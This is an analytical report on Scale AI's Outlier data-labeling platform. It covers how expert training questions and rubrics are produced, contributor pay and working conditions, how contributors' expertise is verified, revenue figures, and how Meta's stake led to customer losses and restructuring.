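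Suppose a developer finds its chatbot unreliable on hard cardiology cases and asks Scale for 2,000 new questions, each with a correct answer and a marking scheme. The order is invented because no published account follows a real one from start to finish, but Outlier and its contributors have described most of the steps.

The developer has to show Scale what it needs before anyone writes a question. Customers in this market hand over unreleased model outputs, safety data and roadmaps, according to Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, so the developer has to trust Scale.

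Scale then has to find cardiologists. Outlier's recruiting page, *Become the expert that AI learns from*, lists cardiology work at up to $50 an hour. Applicants create a profile, choose their subjects, take skill screenings and prove their identity, which typically takes 30 to 90 minutes. Afterwards, they train for the particular project. Contributors complained in Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* that these training sessions were long and unpaid.

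The task can be much harder than ranking two answers. According to Outlier's *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*, contributors write a question that the model gets wrong, a rubric for grading answers to it, and an answer that would score 100%. For a question about which blood thinner suits a patient with failing kidneys, the rubric might give points for the right drug, the right dose and a warning about bleeding. With the rubric, the developer can grade any number of answers without going back to a cardiologist. As models improve, questions they get wrong take longer to find, so a contributor paid a fixed sum per task earns less per hour unless Scale raises the rate.

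Contributors may also have to compete for tasks. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) describes a study by the research group DiPLab and the collective Reversing.Works, based on 35 interviews with European contributors. Outlier released tasks in batches that several people could see at once, and a contributor had to click on a task to claim it. Contributors did not know when the next batch would come, and Outlier did not pay them to wait. They usually had about 20 minutes per task and got half pay if they ran over. This limit may come mostly from simpler projects, since 20 minutes is not long to write a question that a good chatbot can't answer correctly. Scale rejects the study's claims, according to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026).

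Other contributors then check the work. Scale AI calls this peer-to-peer reviewing, and by April 2025 it had piloted a way for contributors to ask for more explanation of the feedback they received. A Dutch contributor quoted in Outlier's advertising describes a progression from contributor to reviewer to quality control. Scale can expand this system quickly, but reviewers only catch errors they understand, and Outlier doesn't say on its recruiting pages whether another cardiologist always reviews the questions a cardiologist writes.

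Scale also uses software to look for anomalies, according to Outlier's *Where the world's foremost experts shape the future of AI*. The developer presumably receives the questions that pass all these checks, along with their answers and rubrics.

In this example Scale chooses the cardiologists. Expert Match, the feature Zhu said Outlier was testing in November 2024, would let the developer find and invite them itself, and each one could accept or decline. A developer that wanted heart surgeons with hospital experience would no longer have to rely on Scale's judgment of who counts as a cardiology expert, but it would be doing some of the recruiting it was paying Scale to do.

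No evidence has turned up that Expert Match got past testing. Scale AI left it out of an April 2025 list of improvements to Outlier, though the list was written for contributors. On its website, Scale now offers customers a more conventional service, in which "Scale's team will match your project to the right experts".

### Scale's revenue and Outlier's part in it

Scale gave its booked revenue for 2024 and 2025 to Forbes, which published it in *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Run rate is a different measure that extrapolates recent revenue to a full year.

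| Year | Booked revenue | Run rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No figure found; below about $650 million | No figure found |
| 2024 | $870 million | $1.5 billion at the end of the year, by Sacra's estimate |
| 2025 | Just under $1 billion | No figure found |
| 2026 | No figure found | No figure found |

Forbes puts Scale's revenue over its entire history at $2.5 billion. Subtracting revenue from 2024 and 2025 leaves roughly $650 million for all other years combined, so 2023 revenue must have been less than that.

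The two figures for 2024 are compatible, because a fast-growing company sells far more per month at the end of the year than its average for that year. But Sacra's estimate implies sales of $125 million a month at the end of 2024, and Scale averaged only about $83 million a month in 2025. Either the estimate was too high or sales fell sharply during 2025.

No sourced figure for generative AI's share of revenue was found either. The closest evidence is in Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025), where Droege, then Scale's interim chief executive, said that the newer applications business was bringing in $200–300 million and that the data business was "very, very large". If he meant annual revenue, data accounted for about $700–800 million of the 2025 total. That would include any labeling for driving systems, as well as chatbot work that never went through Outlier.

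Payments to contributors are a better guide to Outlier's importance to Scale. In November 2024, Zhu wrote that contributors had earned "hundreds of millions of dollars" on Outlier in the past year. Taken literally, that means at least $200 million, or 23% of Scale's 2024 revenue. Outlier's share of revenue was higher still unless Scale sold the work at a loss. This minimum is rough because the phrase is promotional and the two periods differ by a couple of months, but it is enough to show that Outlier was a major part of the company by then.

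### Who counts as an expert

Outlier claimed a network of "over 700,000 MAs, PhDs, and college graduates" on one 2026 recruiting page and more than 900,000 on a later one. On the earlier page, it invites people to join "the top 1% of experts worldwide" and asks for a master's degree or doctorate, completed or in progress. On the later page, it usually requires only undergraduate-level expertise and encourages people to apply even if they aren't sure they qualify. That page lists openings for cardiologists, dermatologists and evaluators of English voice conversations, all at up to $50 an hour.

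Scale AI analyzed its US contributors in 2024 and found that 79% had a bachelor's degree. Of those graduates, 22% had a master's and 8% a doctorate, or about 17% and 6% of all US contributors. The 79% figure is closer to double the rate among American adults than to the "more than triple" Scale claimed, since well over a third of Americans over 25 have a bachelor's degree. Scale has not published the same breakdown for other countries.

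So most of Outlier's American "experts" have just one degree. That isn't necessarily a problem for customers, since a programmer with a bachelor's degree and ten years' experience may judge code better than someone with a new doctorate. One contributor whom Scale AI presented to journalists in April 2025 worked in plumbing sales and was using his background in web development. But customers can't tell from the number of graduates how many people on Outlier could write a good cardiology question.

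Outlier also calls its experts "verified", but it is difficult to know who is using an account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training, including an advertisement showing a screenshot of an Outlier dashboard. The buyer of such an account may be competent, but the identity and education checks apply to the seller.

### What $600 million among 900,000 people means

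Outlier says it has paid out more than $600 million. Divided among 900,000 people, that is about $670 each, which seems very low for a platform that has run since 2023 and advertises earnings of $300 to $1,800 a week.

The average is nearly useless as a measure of pay, because Outlier does not say how many of the 900,000 have ever done a paid task. The count may include people who passed the identity check and then found no work. If only one in ten had earned anything, their average would be about $6,700. Earnings within that group would still differ widely, because it would include both people who tried a single task and people who worked full-time for two years. Both company figures are also rounded minimums.

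Scale's statements suggest that many of the people it counts earn little or nothing. Zhu said "tens of thousands" of contributors had earned hundreds of millions of dollars in the year to November 2024. If fewer than 100,000 people shared at least $200 million, that works out at more than $2,000 each in one year, three times the $670 average. That same month, Scale AI wrote of "hundreds of thousands" of contributors finding work on Outlier. The larger number may have included people who had signed up but earned nothing that year.

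The DiPLab study covers people who worked regularly. According to Carrer, they averaged about €1,200 a month, roughly twice what the $670 average implies a contributor earned in their whole time on Outlier. That monthly income was still about 30% below the local cost of living. The sample of 35 Europeans, most of them graduates in expensive countries, doesn't represent all contributors, but at least they are known to have done the work.

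The company's numbers require some care. The page that claims 900,000 experts also says, further down, that Outlier has helped "over 9,000,000 experts" gain experience. The larger figure is probably a typing error; if it were correct, the average payment would be $67.

### What happened after Meta bought 49% of Scale

Meta's $14.3 billion was to go to Scale's existing shareholders, not into expanding Outlier, according to terms Weinberg reported in *Meta to Pay Nearly $15 Billion for Scale AI Stake* before the deal closed. (Weinberg put the price at $14.8 billion.) The deal gave customers that competed with Meta a reason to worry, because they were sending their plans to a company that Meta now half owned.

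*How Meta's Scale Deal Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025) reported that Meta's rivals were leaving Scale for other data companies within days of the deal. Google's exit was potentially the most expensive. Reuters, citing unnamed people, reported that Google planned to cut ties with Scale. Sacra says Google had intended to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, nearly a quarter of Scale's revenue for the previous year.

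OpenAI's withdrawal is more awkward for Outlier because OpenAI said it needed more specialized data, a reason unrelated to Meta. A spokesperson told Bloomberg, in a story that Fortune republished, that OpenAI had decided over the previous six to 12 months that Scale was not the best fit. By then OpenAI was building models that reason through problems and act with little supervision. OpenAI had some motive to play down Meta's part, and its finance chief had said only a week earlier that it intended to keep working with Scale. But Forbes had already reported that OpenAI had been winding down the work for months, which supports the spokesperson's account.

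A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI had come to rely more on newer suppliers, including Mercor, which used to recruit tech workers and now finds experts to train AI. Sacra also names Invisible, Prolific and the student recruiting site Handshake as likely to benefit from the move toward smaller groups of verified experts.

In July 2025 Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff. *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (Jackson, 2025) reports that it also cut 500 contractors. Droege told staff in a memo that Scale had expanded its generative-AI capacity "too quickly". Field reported in The Verge, in *Scale AI lays off 200 employees*, that Droege was reducing 16 generative-AI teams to five, one of them devoted to experts. According to The American Bazaar, Droege also wrote of winning back "customers that have slowed down work with us", so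 the layoffs were not purely a correction for expanding too fast.

Outlier contributors told Business Insider about pay cuts and shrinking workloads, and some were leaving. The account is based on five current and former contractors and some internal correspondence, which is limited evidence for such a large platform, but it is consistent with the loss of big customers.

Scale sued Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a former head of engagement management downloaded more than 100 documents, including customer strategies, while in contact with Mercor (Bloomberg Law, *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft*, 2025). The allegations, if true, suggest that the two companies were competing for customers at least as much as for experts, who can sign up with both.

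Droege told Axios that same month that Scale had "grown every single month since the deal happened". That could be true even if Google's exit was costly, since the growth may have started from a much lower level. Scale's revenue rose by a little under 15% from 2024 to 2025.

### Expert data or mass labor?

The evidence that data became Scale's core business is stronger than the evidence that expert data did. Data still brought in far more revenue than applications in late 2025, and Outlier's payouts show that a good part of that revenue came from chatbot work. But those payouts went to generalists as well as specialists, and nobody has published the split. OpenAI's complaint also suggests that Scale had trouble with the most demanding work even as it marketed itself as the place to find experts.

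Others see Outlier as mass labor with a more selective image. Jonas Valente, an Oxford researcher who worked on the Fairwork ratings, told Perrigo that much of Scale's value lay in "hundreds of thousands of underpaid and poorly protected workers". His research covered Remotasks, so it doesn't establish whether the same is true of Outlier. The work Outlier's recruits ended up doing is better evidence. In *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, Down (2026) reported for The Guardian that Scale had recruited specialists in medicine, physics and economics. Yet some of the work required no such expertise. Workers on the platform described collecting other people's personal data from social media, and the assignments Down uncovered included transcribing the soundtracks of pornography.

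Scale's closure of a Dallas team later in 2025 supports both views. The team, called the New Projects Organization, had just over a dozen contractors who did generalist work such as improving chatbots' writing, according to Telecom Live's *ScaleAl, in which Mark Zuckerberg invested $14.3 billion, lays off entire team*. Scale told Business Insider, which broke the story, that the industry was moving toward expert work. *Scale AI Cuts Generalist AI Team in Dallas*, from Burnaby House, reports that Scale then invited the laid-off contractors to join Outlier. So demand was shifting toward expert work, but Scale also directed generalists it no longer needed to its platform for experts.

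Outlier can be selective despite its size, because a pool of 900,000 could easily contain a few hundred excellent cardiologists and a strict screening test could find them. On the available evidence, it is a mass platform on which some projects are highly selective. The share of paid hours that require specialist knowledge is missing from that evidence, but Scale could calculate it from its own project records.

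### Outlier's customers and role in late 2026

Outlier still says its contributors train AI for OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, more than a year after OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale. The simplest explanation is that the list is old, since companies often keep advertising a famous client after the work has ended. Nieman Lab named the same three companies as Scale's customers in early 2025, before the Meta deal.

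OpenAI may also have kept some work with Scale or come back. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scale's frontier data team in December 2026 as serving OpenAI and Google. If that is accurate, both withdrawals were incomplete or temporary. But the description is background in a story about layoffs, and the article cites no contract or named source for it.

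Other recent customer lists don't help much in identifying Scale's current customers. noyb counts Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic among Scale's best-known customers, but its links for the AI companies lead to press articles, at least one of which predates the Meta deal. Without a statement from OpenAI, its inclusion is evidence that it was a customer, but only weak evidence that it still is. Meta is the most likely of the five to be a current customer, since it owns nearly half of Scale.

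Scale has been moving its investment away from data labeling. According to Forbes, Droege's first priority as chief executive was to shift that money toward helping large companies and governments build their own AI applications. Rijo notes that in May 2026 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on one agreement with Scale from $100 million to $500 million, though it is not obliged to spend that much. Two months later Scale hired Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, to run the company. In *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, Dina (2026) read the hire as a sign of the same move toward business customers.

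Scale's data business is still operating. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, posted on Scale's blog on 5 December, Fenkell (2026) wrote that the company had turned down revenue by refusing to sell data to Chinese labs, a policy meant to reassure American developers. Days earlier, Scale had confirmed that it was cutting jobs on its frontier data team. A source put the number in the dozens. A spokesperson said that Scale was "continuing to invest" in the business and restructuring the team to suit its customers, according to Faisal. The cuts affected Scale's own employees, and the company has not said whether Outlier contributors will have less work.
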